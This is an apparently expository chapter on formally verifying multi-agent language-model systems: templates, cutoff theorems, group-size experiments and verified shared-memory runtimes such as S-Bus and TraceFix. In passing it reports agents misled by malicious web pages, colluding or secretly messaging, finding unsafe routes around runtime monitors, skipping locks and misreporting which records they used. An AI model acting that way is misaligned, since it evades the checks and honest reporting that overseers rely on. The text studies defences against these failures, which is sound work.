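Every proof so far starts from a template, which lists an agent's local states and the steps it can take from each one. An engineer can write this list for a train or a cache from its design. An agent built on a language model comes with no such list, because the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text in its context, and there are far too many possible texts to list. The developer therefore has to choose a template, and a proof covers the real agents only if the template includes every step they can take.

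A developer has three practical choices: write a workflow that calls the model only at fixed points, query the model in every state and record what it does, or allow every action that the agent's tools permit.

### A workflow around the model

In a workflow, ordinary code decides the order of the steps. For a refund, the code might load the request, ask the model to answer "pay" or "refuse", and run the matching branch. The template's local states are positions in the code. Where the code calls the model, the template has one transition for each answer that the code accepts. The proof must hold for every one of these answers, so it does not require knowing how often the model answers "pay".

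The same approach works for an orchestrator. Its code can fix the stages that each sub-task goes through, from creation to completion or failure, and let the model choose only which agent or tool gets the sub-task.

This template is correct only if the code controls the order of the steps. A prompt that tells the model to follow the same steps doesn't guarantee that order. Some of Cursor's early agents updated the shared file without holding the lock, so a template that required the lock before every update would have left out a step they took. The code also needs a fixed response to answers it doesn't recognise, such as treating them as "refuse".

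### Querying the model in every state

A developer can also try to extract the template from the model itself. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that does this for a single agent. The user supplies a model of the environment, in which each action leads to certain next states with known probabilities. The user also supplies one function that describes a state in words and another that reads an action from the reply. The tool then works as follows:

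1. Describe the starting state in a prompt and ask the language model for an action.
2. Add every state to which that action can lead.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
4. Pass the result to a model checker, which computes the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

The researchers tested five open models, small enough to run on one ordinary computer, on three tasks. In one, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it and often slips sideways. In another, it trades shares and must not go bankrupt.

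| Model | Falls through the ice | States | Time | Goes bankrupt | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 98% | 17 | 15,276 s | No result in 5 hours | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 17 | 13 s | 15% | 691 | 678 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 96% | 17 | 3 s | 0% | 48 | 10 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 17 | 14 s | 0% | 94 | 133 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 4 | 0.5 s | 0% | 48 | 8 s |

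In the third task, driving a taxi, three of the models were certain to run out of fuel and two never did. For comparison, a small network trained specifically for each task had an 18 per cent chance of falling through the ice and never went bankrupt or ran out of fuel.

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is less impressive because it reached only four states. The goal is six moves from the start, so Mistral never reached it. Most of the running time went on waiting for the language models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state on the ice.

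In principle, this could supply a template for a cutoff theorem. If agents share one record, the developer would query the model once for each combination of local state and record value. With 10 local states and 5 values, that is 50 queries, however many agents there are. But Gross and colleagues restrict their method to agents that have no memory and that, because the random seed is fixed, always give the same reply to the same prompt.

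Memory quickly makes the number of queries too large. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extracts the behaviour of agents that repeatedly choose between two words and remember their last five encounters. Each encounter adds one of four pairs of words to an agent's memory, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. If agents remembered 20 encounters, there would be about 1.5 trillion. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) instead verifies neural agents with memory by solving a constraint problem, and tests the method in standard simulated environments.

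Randomness is the more basic problem. Language models usually pick their next token at random, and Flint and colleagues give the standard formula for the probability of token i:

> P(i) = e^(w_i/T) / Σ_j e^(w_j/T)

Here w_i is the model's score for the token, and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. An exponential is never zero, so every allowed answer has a nonzero probability in every state. A safety proof has to include every possible step, so the extracted template would permit all of these answers in every state, and the queries would have been unnecessary.

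The developer could leave very unlikely actions out of the template, but that becomes riskier as the system grows. If the template omits actions with a probability of one in a million, and 3,000 agents make 1,000 choices each, about three of those three million choices could be actions that the template lacks. Fixing the seed avoids this only if the deployed agents use the same seed.

### The most general agent

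The most general agent can make any tool call that its permissions allow, with any arguments, at any moment. It has no plan and no prompt. A proof about it also covers real agents, and the argument has four premises:

1. An agent can change the shared state only through tool calls.
2. The runtime carries out only the calls that the agent's permissions allow, and each call has the effect described in the model of the system.
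3. The most general agent can make all of these calls in any order.
4. A safety invariant holds if no possible run violates it.

The first three premises imply that every run of the real system is also a run of the model. So if no run of the model violates the invariant, no run of the real system does either.

The conclusion holds whatever the language models do, because their behaviour can affect only which permitted calls the agents make. It holds even if a malicious web page misleads an agent, the provider replaces the model, agents make correlated errors or send each other secret messages, or all 3,000 agents work together to break the rule.

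The template also makes agents symmetric whenever they have the same permissions, even if they run different language models with different prompts.

It also often makes the cutoff very small. If each call is atomic and the runtime treats calls from all agents alike, a single most general agent can make the same calls in the same order as any run of 3,000 agents, and the shared state will change in the same way. One agent is therefore enough to check any invariant about the shared state. In the memory with eight slots, for example, a single most general agent can push out the safety notice.

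A check with one agent is not enough if the runtime distinguishes between callers. For example, a rule might require one agent to request a payment and a different one to approve it. A single agent could never complete a payment, so the check would miss every fault in how the system handles completed payments.

A proof can fail to match the implementation in its first two premises. An agent with access to a command line may be able to edit the database file without using the tool that protects it. The list of permitted calls must then include such edits, and few invariants will hold. METR's finding that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages shows that developers can be wrong about what agents have access to. The second premise fails if the runtime's "atomic claim" is really a read followed by a write. However, both premises concern permissions and ordinary code, which people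 know how to test and verify, and the template removes the need to predict what a language model will do.

### What the interface cannot enforce

Consider a payments tool that takes a request number and an amount. For each request, a record holds "free" or "taken". If the record holds "taken", the tool rejects the call. Otherwise it writes "taken" in the same atomic operation and then sends one payment. No other tool can change the record or send money. A developer may want to prove two invariants:

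- The tool never sends two payments for the same request.
- The tool never pays a customer who is not entitled to a refund.

The first can be proved the same way as the atomic ticket. The inductive invariant is that no request has more than one payment, sent or pending, and that any request with a payment has "taken" in its record. No tool call can make this false, regardless of how many agents there are or which language models they run.

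The second invariant fails even with one agent, because a most general agent can ask the tool to pay someone who has no claim. The interface permits this violation, so a better proof method would not help, even though a real agent might commit it only once in ten thousand requests. The tool cannot check whether a customer is entitled to a refund, because that depends on the meaning of a letter and the tool receives only two numbers.

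Developers can sometimes replace part of such an invariant with a condition that the interface can enforce. For example, the tool could block payment until an employee has approved the request. Developers could then prove "no payment without approval", but not that the employee was right to approve the request.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this for an agent that manages a calendar. In their example, a user's medical appointment clashes with a meeting, and the agent reveals the reason for the clash in an email to a colleague. Because the requirement that emails leave out private information is too vague to verify, they replace it with a rule that no email may contain data labelled as private from the recipient. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against this rule before running it.

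Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a fixed length, quickly found leaks in a model of the design without the rule and none with it. This result does not cover longer runs, and it relies on correct labels. If a calendar labels the appointment's title "public", the email can still reveal it.

A developer cannot use the most general agent to prove that work gets done, either. That agent may never call a tool, so the model includes runs in which no customer gets a refund. The developer has to test separately whether the real agents get work done.

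*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for language-model agents. Most specification work uses temporal logic, a family of languages with operators such as "in every run, at every moment". Model checking is the most common verification method. The most mature way to enforce a rule is runtime monitoring, in which a program watches an agent's actions and blocks those that break the rule. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

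In another study, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The model of the most general agent already includes those routes, since it contains every route that the tools allow.

The rule can also be written down incorrectly. On one benchmark, language models translated requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25 to 34 per cent of the time. A correct proof can therefore concern the wrong invariant. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty grade, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains, so these percentages could change a great deal.

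### Group size and learned behaviour

For invariants that depend on judgement, developers can only test. They might hope that if 20 agents behave well together, 3,000 will too. Several recent experiments examine how a group's behaviour changes with its size.

Flint and colleagues used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words every round. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. They extracted the probability of each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories from four language models, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to tens of thousands of agents without querying the models again.

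Almost all groups eventually settled on one word, and which word they chose was more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63, 72, 98 and about 100 per cent of runs ended with "African" at four increasing group sizes. The size at which the outcome became predictable ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A group could also reverse its members' individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

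To explain this, the researchers tracked x_k, the fraction of agents with memory k, in an infinitely large group:

> dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

An agent's memory changes whenever it meets another agent, which gives the term −x_k. The sum adds the agents that move to memory k after an agent with memory i meets one with memory j, which happens with probability P_k(i, j). This model is counter abstraction with fractions of agents instead of counts. In a very large group, chance fluctuations average out, and the equation determines which word wins.

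These results do not contradict any cutoff theorem. The template is the same at every size because the prompt does not include the group's size. Group size changes only the probability of each outcome, while a safety invariant concerns which outcomes are possible. Every agent always has some chance of choosing either word, so any group of two or more can settle on either. The invariant "the group never settles on the less favoured word" is therefore false at every size, even though thousands of simulated runs of a large group may contain no violation.

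A different problem arises when the prompt itself grows with the group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of all the other agents' opinions, A or B, and asked it to choose one. They fitted the probability of choosing A with the formula

> P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60 per cent hold A, then m is 0.2, and an agent chooses A with probability 0.60 if β is 1, and 0.83 if β is 4.

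For most models, β fell as the group grew. Above a critical size, agreement would take impractically long. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

This template does not fit a cutoff theorem, which needs a single template for all group sizes, because an agent with 29 names in its prompt behaves differently from one with 999. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) reports that this effect disappeared for GPT-4o when the prompt also stated how many agents held each opinion, and the model's β no longer fell with group size. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, showed no decline even without these counts.

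Itkin attributes the decline to the difficulty of reading a long list. That may be only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o had no such difficulty when it only had to say which opinion was more common, and De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that longer lists made little difference to simple counting. The difficulty may arise only when the model has to read the list and choose an opinion in the same step. The critical sizes are also uncertain. Itkin uses a less demanding definition of agreement and puts GPT-4o's critical size at about 900.

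A majority rule does not fit the theorems about guards, even when the prompt contains a perfect count. If an agent acts when at least three others support it, adding idle agents never makes that condition false, but if it acts only when more than half of the others support it, enough idle agents can prevent it from acting, so the family is not monotone. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise points out that in a network it matters whether an agent responds to the number of its contacts or to the fraction of them. A developer who wants to use a cutoff theorem should therefore find out which one the agents respond to.

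Results from one generation of models may not apply to the next. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated this kind of experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly in groups of 50. They added a second number to the formula to represent an agent's own bias towards one opinion. In tests on three models with 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the bias tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be somewhat easier to push away from the opinion their members prefer.

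Such a push can have a lasting effect. In one experiment, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50. The group switched to the opinion it had not originally favoured, and kept it after the 35 left. For a different pair of opinions, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss a change like this. The agents in the experiment had no tools or memory and only stated opinions, so it doesn't show how often agents with real tasks would act on such a change.

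Itkin also examines a weaker sense in which a few agents can represent many. He replaces each language-model agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's answers, then uses these formulas to predict the average behaviour of a large group. If all n agents react to the same figure for the whole group, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If each community of agents receives its own distorted figure, the error stops shrinking as agents are added. This pattern held for 12 of 13 sets of answers, which came from models by five companies. However, predicting the average accurately gives little evidence that an invariant holds when a single agent can violate it.

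The result of a size test also depends on whether the tester keeps the number or the share of harmful agents constant. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market in which some agents spread harmful information. A run counted as a collapse if the information spread widely and prices or trading were severely disrupted within 30 simulated days. The probability of collapse reached 50 per cent with about 5 harmful agents out of 100 (4.7 per cent) and with about 44 out of 2,000 (2.2 per cent).

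A market with 3 per cent harmful agents would therefore usually survive a test with 100 agents but usually collapse with 2,000. If the number of harmful agents is fixed instead of the proportion, a larger market is harmed less. The size effect also appeared when the simulated agents followed fixed rules, so it does not depend on how language models process long prompts. As with Kouvaros's faulty robots, when the limit is on the proportion of bad agents, results from a small system cannot simply be applied to a large one.

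Group size can change which agents a system ends up with. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) let cooperative and selfish strategies compete over many generations in three games where individual and shared interests conflict. Depending on the game, cooperative strategies made up 18 to 56 per cent of the final population with groups of 4, but only 9 to 19 per cent with groups of 64. With groups of 64, the agents' total welfare also collapsed in all three games. If a system keeps copying its most successful agents, test results for its current agents may not apply to later ones.

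## What has been verified in agent runtimes with shared memory

Some developers of agent runtimes now use model checkers and formal proofs as well as tests. Four works from 2026 do this for agents that share state, and they differ in what they establish and for how many agents. Three are single-author preprints, two of them by the same person. All four describe their systems in TLA+, a language for specifying states and steps, and check them with its model checker, TLC.

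### One writer at a time

When one agent changes a shared document, many frameworks send the whole document to all the others again. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, adapts a protocol from processor caches so that agents fetch a document only when their copy is out of date. In simulations with four agents, this saved 84 to 95 per cent of the tokens. A central service, the authority, keeps the official version, and each agent's copy has one of four labels:

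- **Modified:** the agent has changed its copy but has not yet committed the change.
- **Exclusive:** the agent owns the document and may write to it.
- **Shared:** the copy is valid, and other agents may have valid copies too.
- **Invalid:** the agent must fetch the document before using it.

Parakhin's check covers three agents and one document. TLC explored about 2,400 states and found no violation of three invariants: at most one agent is in the Modified state, the version number never decreases, and no agent uses an outdated copy for too long. Parakhin expects the same for ten agents because the specification is symmetric, but adds, "I have not verified it and will not claim it."

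Symmetry would not be a sufficient reason, since it gives no cutoff. For the invariant that at most one agent is in Modified, however, a short induction settles every size. It only has to go through the possible steps:

| Step by agent a | Change of labels | Agents in Modified afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | None | The same as before |
| Fetch | a goes from Invalid to Shared | The same as before |
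| Upgrade | a goes from Shared to Exclusive, and all others become Invalid | None |
| Write | a goes from Exclusive or Modified to Modified, and all others become Invalid | Only a |
| Commit | a goes from Modified to Shared | One fewer than before |

Every step preserves the invariant that at most one agent is in Modified. All agents start in Shared, so the invariant holds for any number of agents. Unlike "at most one agent acts" for the atomic ticket, this invariant needs no strengthening, because a write makes all other copies Invalid in the same step.

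The printed specification has other problems, which appear with one or two agents. It omits the commit step that the paper describes. It also defines an agent's staleness as its total number of reads minus the version number of its copy, and limits this to 3. An agent starts with no reads and version 1, so its fifth read gives 5 − 1 = 4, which violates the limit even when n = 1. Parakhin reports no violation, so the check presumably used a restriction that the printed version lacks. The check needed some restriction anyway, because version numbers could otherwise grow forever and the search would never end.

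A two-agent run also shows that the single-writer invariant allows an agent to hold an old version marked as valid. Agent 1 upgrades and writes, and agent 2 then fetches the document. Agent 1 is now in Modified, and agent 2 is in Shared with the old version. The invariant permits this because it only limits how many agents are in Modified. If it had also required all other copies to be Invalid while an agent is in Modified, a check with two agents would have found the problem in three steps.

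### When the message arrives late

The induction relies on an upgrade or a write changing every agent's label in one atomic operation. In the protocol that agents would actually run, however, the authority sends invalidation messages over an event bus, and each agent changes its label only when its message arrives. The setting Parakhin recommends delays the messages further, until the writer commits.

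To show that invalidation is necessary, Parakhin removed it from the upgrade step and reports that just two agents could then break the invariant by both becoming owners and writing. In the printed specification, however, the first write would still make the other copy Invalid, so this run is possible only if writes don't invalidate other copies either. A late invalidation message has the same effect as a missing one until it arrives.

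The authority could prevent that run by refusing a second owner until the first has committed. But an owner may crash, so the authority takes ownership back after a lease, which lasts 30 seconds by default. This makes another run possible:

| Step | What happens | Owner according to the authority | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Agent 1 is writing | Agent 1 | Modified | Invalid |
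| 1 | The lease ends, and the authority sends agent 1 an invalidation message | Nobody | Modified | Invalid |
| 2 | Agent 2 fetches the last committed version | Nobody | Modified | Shared |
| 3 | Agent 2 upgrades | Agent 2 | Modified | Exclusive |
| 4 | Agent 2 writes before the message reaches agent 1 | Agent 2 | Modified | Modified |

Slow language models make this more likely. On cloud machines under heavy load, where model responses took more than 20 seconds, Parakhin saw leases expire while agents were still preparing valid writes.

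Both runs would appear in a model with two agents and delayed messages, but not in one with ten agents and instant messages. The weak assumption is therefore atomicity, and checking more agents would not have exposed it.

One repair is for the authority to reject commits from any agent it no longer lists as the owner. Two agents may still be in Modified at once, but only one of them can change the official version. This weaker invariant depends on a single atomic check inside the authority, so delayed messages cannot break it.

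### Four anomalies and how far their witnesses carry

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studies a more general model. An agent begins an operation by reading some records and the list of available tools. It then generates its answer, which may take minutes, and finally commits all its writes in one atomic operation. Khan defines four things that can go wrong:

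| Anomaly | Definition | Witness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale generation | An agent reads a record, another agent writes a different value to it, and the first agent then commits | Two agents, one record |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that was on the list when it read the list but is gone when it commits | Two agents, two tools |
| Causal cascade | An operation stays committed although it depended on another operation that the runtime has cancelled | Two operations |
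| Tool-effect reordering | An operation issues two or more writes, and the runtime carries out the same writes in a different order | One agent, two records |

For stale generation, the exact condition concerns two operations i and j by different agents, and a record that i reads and j writes:

> read time of i < write time of j < write time of i, and the value i read ≠ the value j wrote

The double refund fits this definition, with agent 2's operation as i and agent 1's as j. In Khan's example, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. Giving every agent an accurate snapshot of the memory when it starts does not prevent this error, because the snapshot can become outdated while the agent generates its answer.

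Like the double refund, all these witnesses remain valid in larger systems, because each definition requires only that one or two operations with certain features exist. Adding idle agents and unused records leaves those operations possible.

A check that finds no violation with a few agents does not show that a larger system is safe. Khan modelled CodeCRDT, a system in which agents write code in parallel, and one version of the model passed an exhaustive check of 9,348,770 states with two agents, one record and three operations. With three agents and six or nine operations, TLC explored more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finding a violation, but it did not finish, so these runs do not rule out violations even for three agents. Khan describes them as "bounded confidence, not proof" and says that extending them to larger systems would take an inductive argument.

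### Runtimes with proofs for any number of agents

Khan supplies such arguments for several runtimes, using Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs in the language Rust. The work contains 274 separate proof obligations. Some of them show that a program for detecting the anomalies in a log reports exactly the cases that its formal specification describes. Others show that three runtimes prevent stale generation:

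- **Locking.** An agent must lock the records before it reads them. The proof shows that each record has at most one holder in every reachable state.
- **A check at every commit.** Agents work without locks, and the runtime rejects an operation if any record it read has changed since.
- **A check only for operations that write.** The runtime skips the comparison if an operation writes nothing. The proof therefore assumes that every operation writes something.

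These proofs use inductive invariants and do not fix the number of agents. The commit check, for example, compares one agent's reads with the current records. Other agents can cause a rejection by changing those records, but no number of them can make an outdated operation pass.

The third runtime's closure assumption failed in 3 of 100 sessions with real language models. In these sessions, an agent read a ticket and passed its decision to the next agent without writing to the shared memory. The ticket changed in the meantime, but the runtime had nothing to check because it did not treat the agents' conversation as shared state.

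Preventing one anomaly does not prevent the others. In a test with 700 scripted runs, snapshot isolation removed all stale generation but left phantom tools in 21.1 per cent of runs, because its check at commit covered the records an agent had read but not the list of tools.

Khan therefore adds a separate mechanism for each remaining anomaly:

- **Causal cascade.** The runtime records which operations each operation depends on, directly or indirectly. If it cancels one, it cancels all those that depend on it.
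- **Tool-effect reordering.** The runtime holds back each effect until all the effects issued before it have completed.
- **Phantom tool.** The runtime rejects an operation if its tool has disappeared or changed, or lets the agent use the version it originally saw.

The mechanism for causal cascades also worked on replayed sessions from three families of language models. The runtime prevented the cascade in all 120 sessions where a supervisor withdrew a plan that other work depended on. Khan has tested the mechanisms for reordering and phantom tools only on artificial schedules.

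These proofs for any number of agents still depend on three unproved assumptions that Rust's lock behaves as the model describes. Khan also tested the locking pattern against the reorderings of memory operations that modern processors allow, but only for two, three and four threads, which have 2, 6 and 24 possible executions.

### What protection costs and where it is needed

A rejected commit wastes the model's work, but Khan found that checking every commit used only about 8 per cent more tokens on one of three workloads, and could not detect an increase on the other two. Locking cost more where agents had to wait for each other. When three agents handled a ticket in turn, it raised the cost per session by 62 per cent with GPT-4o and by 124 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

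The overhead of checking depends on how often agents conflict. In another test, with up to 16 agents writing to the same record, each rejected commit required roughly one additional generation. That matches the earlier calculation for agents that restart after a conflict, but the test doesn't show how a runtime would perform with hundreds of agents retrying at once.

How often stale generation occurs depends on the team's design. It appeared in 90 of 100 sessions in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace. It never appeared in 500 sessions of five other designs, whose tools kept no shared state. Khan's detector also found none in 600 recorded runs from six existing agent frameworks, few of which involved agents reading and then writing shared records. These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is among teams that do share memory.

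Not every stale read changes what an agent does. Khan repeated decisions with the current value in place of the stale one. A reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, an engineer's in 18 of 33, and an editor's in none of 100. The editor was writing a text that did not depend on what it had read. A developer who used the detector to estimate how often stale reads cause harm would therefore get too high a figure.

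Khan also found problems in software that people already use. The clearest case is deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one write replaced another without an error. Khan reproduced this lost update with the project's own regression test for an open issue, and proved that a model of the fix prevents it. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, Khan observed tool-effect reordering without modifying the output of the component that runs the tools.

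### A server that logs what agents read

*S-Bus*, also by Khan, describes a server that sits between agents and their shared records. The server logs which version of each record an agent reads. When the agent commits a change to one record, the server compares the logged versions of all the other records the agent read with the current versions, and rejects the change if any is out of date.

Suppose four agents work on a database program. Two of them read a record that says the program uses PostgreSQL, and start writing a migration script and some tests. Another agent then changes the record to SQLite. With the log, the server rejects both commits, and the two agents have to read the record again. Locking the script and the tests would not help, just as locks on written objects would not have prevented the failure that Lyu and colleagues recorded.

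The evidence for this design includes both bounded checks and a general proof:

| Method | Agents | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive check | 3 | 20,763,484 states |
| Exhaustive check with lower limits | 4 | 2,811,301 states |
| Formal proof | Any number | 687 proof obligations |

The four-agent check adds an agent but allows fewer versions and retries than the three-agent check, so it has fewer states and does not simply extend the three-agent result. Under the small-scope hypothesis, shrinking other limits along with the number of agents is a reasonable way to find bugs, but it gives no guarantee for larger limits.

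The general proof shows that whenever the server accepts a commit, every other record in the agent's log is at its current version. The server compares the versions and makes the change under one lock, so no other commit can happen in between. The condition involves only one agent's log and the current records, so the proof holds for any number of agents. Given this proof, the bounded checks are mainly useful for finding mistakes in the model.

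The proof relies on one unproved axiom, a basic fact about functions that is commonly assumed in TLA+ proofs. A larger gap is that no proof connects the model to the Rust program. Tests support that connection. With up to 64 agents, the server and two comparison systems built on the databases PostgreSQL and Redis rejected a total of 427,308 conflicting commits, and none of the three accepted a corrupt one. If the developer runs several copies of the server and one fails, an outdated commit can get through for about 5 milliseconds.

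### Reads that the server cannot see

The server can log only reads that pass through it, so it misses when an agent relies on text already in its context. On one set of software tasks with four agents, 73.9 per cent of references to shared records were invisible to the server in the step where they occurred. The figure ranged from 51.1 to 83.6 per cent depending on the type of task.

If an agent reads a record in step 5 and uses it from memory in step 12, the log still contains the version from step 5, and the server will reject a commit if that record has changed. The 73.9 per cent is therefore not the share of outdated information that the server misses. In another experiment, the log contained 99.8 per cent of the records that agents reported using, most of them from earlier steps.

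The agents' reports are not fully reliable. In a sample of 400 cases, a human annotator judged that 49 per cent of the claimed uses were not genuine. *S-Bus* infers that the log covers less than 70 per cent of genuine uses, but this does not follow. If the log misses only 0.2 per cent of claimed uses and about half of all claims are genuine, it misses at most about 0.4 per cent of the genuine claimed uses. The main uncertainty is about records that agents used without reporting them, which the 99.8 per cent figure does not cover.

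Even a complete log may not record what an agent's work is based on. One version of the system detected references to old records and reread those records on the agent's behalf. The log then listed the current versions, as the proof requires, so the server accepted the commits. But the agent had not revised its text, which still depended on the old versions. All 20 trials ended with corrupted results, as they did without any protection.

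A further experiment shows that the invariant does not prevent contradictions. Several agents wrote to one shared document, and a language model judged whether the result contradicted itself. It found contradictions in 100 per cent of the results with the server's protection and 85.6 per cent without it. Without protection, later writes erased earlier ones, which removed some contradictions. With protection, the server made agents retry until the document contained all their contributions, including those that disagreed.

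This is consistent with the proof, because the invariant concerns versions, not meaning. When each agent wrote to its own record, the results were coherent with or without protection. To get a coherent document from many authors, a developer needs to add a step, such as an editor that resolves disagreements, and test it separately.

### Repairing protocols with counterexamples

The remaining work also involves messages. Agents that wait for each other can deadlock, so that none can continue. For example, agent 1 may hold lock A and wait for lock B while agent 2 holds B and waits for A. Agents can also livelock, meaning they keep acting but make no progress.

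Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a language model to design a protocol that avoids such failures, and a model checker to correct it:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and the message channels between agents.
2. It writes a program for each agent that specifies when to take a lock and when to send or wait for a message. Where an agent has to make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft, the program allows every outcome.
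3. TLC checks every order of steps and every outcome. If it finds a violation, it returns the run that leads there.
4. The language model uses this run to repair the program, and TLC checks it again.

In one task, seven agents used 6 locks and 17 message channels to produce a survey paper. The model checker TLC found that a central agent could stop before another had finished its revisions, leaving three more agents waiting forever. After two repairs, a search of 7.7 million states found no violation.

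The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with a fixed team of three to seven agents. Thirty of the protocols passed on the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Each check took less than a minute. The checks cover deadlocks, exclusive use of locks, and locks or messages left over at the end, but not livelocks.

The researchers set a maximum length for each message queue to keep the search finite. A protocol that could exceed this length fails the check, so the limit excludes none of a passing protocol's possible runs. No similar check covers the number of agents. Each agent has its own program, so adding an eighth agent to a seven-agent protocol would require new code and perhaps new channels. Verifying the protocol for seven agents therefore establishes nothing about teams of eight or more.

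Adding agents to a team also affects deadlocks differently from violations such as a double refund. If a deadlock means that no agent can take a step, adding one agent that can still act removes the deadlock, even though the others remain stuck. So this family need not be monotone, and a cutoff proof would have to treat deadlocks separately.

### From a verified protocol to real agents

After the check, Xia and colleagues put each agent's program into its prompt. A monitor rejects any message or lock that is not part of the design. In a comparison where only the protocol differed, deadlocks and livelocks occurred in 31.1 per cent of runs with unverified protocols and 14.1 per cent with verified ones. The difference was largest in runs with deliberately introduced faults.

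Agents can still deadlock when their protocol has been verified to be deadlock-free, because they can depart from the programs in their prompts. Suppose the protocol tells every agent to take lock A before lock B. If one agent takes B first, the monitor accepts the request because B is one of the declared locks, and the deadlock from the example above becomes possible again. In the researchers' main comparison, 8.8 per cent of monitored runs ended in deadlock, which they attribute to agents taking steps in the wrong order.

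They suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in its program and reject steps that come too early. The runtime would then enforce the order the proof assumes.

The results of all four works can be compared by separating what people checked at fixed sizes from what they proved in general:

| Work | Agents checked | Kind of evidence | Sizes covered | Assumptions left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
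| Parakhin | 3 | Exhaustive check within limits | 3; every size for the single-writer invariant, by the induction above | Invalidation reaches all agents at once |
| Khan, anomalies | 1 or 2 | Witnesses | The size of the witness and every larger size | The runtime has no protection against the anomaly |
| Khan, clean runs | 2; 3 in part | Bounded checks | 2, within the limit on operations | Larger systems behave in the same way |
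| Khan, runtimes | No fixed number | Formal proofs | Every size | Locks work as modelled, and agents share state only through the runtime |
| *S-Bus* | 3; 4 with lower limits | Exhaustive checks and a formal proof | Every size | The program matches the model, and the log contains every read that matters |
| Xia and colleagues | 3 to 7, depending on the task | Exhaustive check of each protocol | Only the team in that task | Agents follow the verified order of steps |
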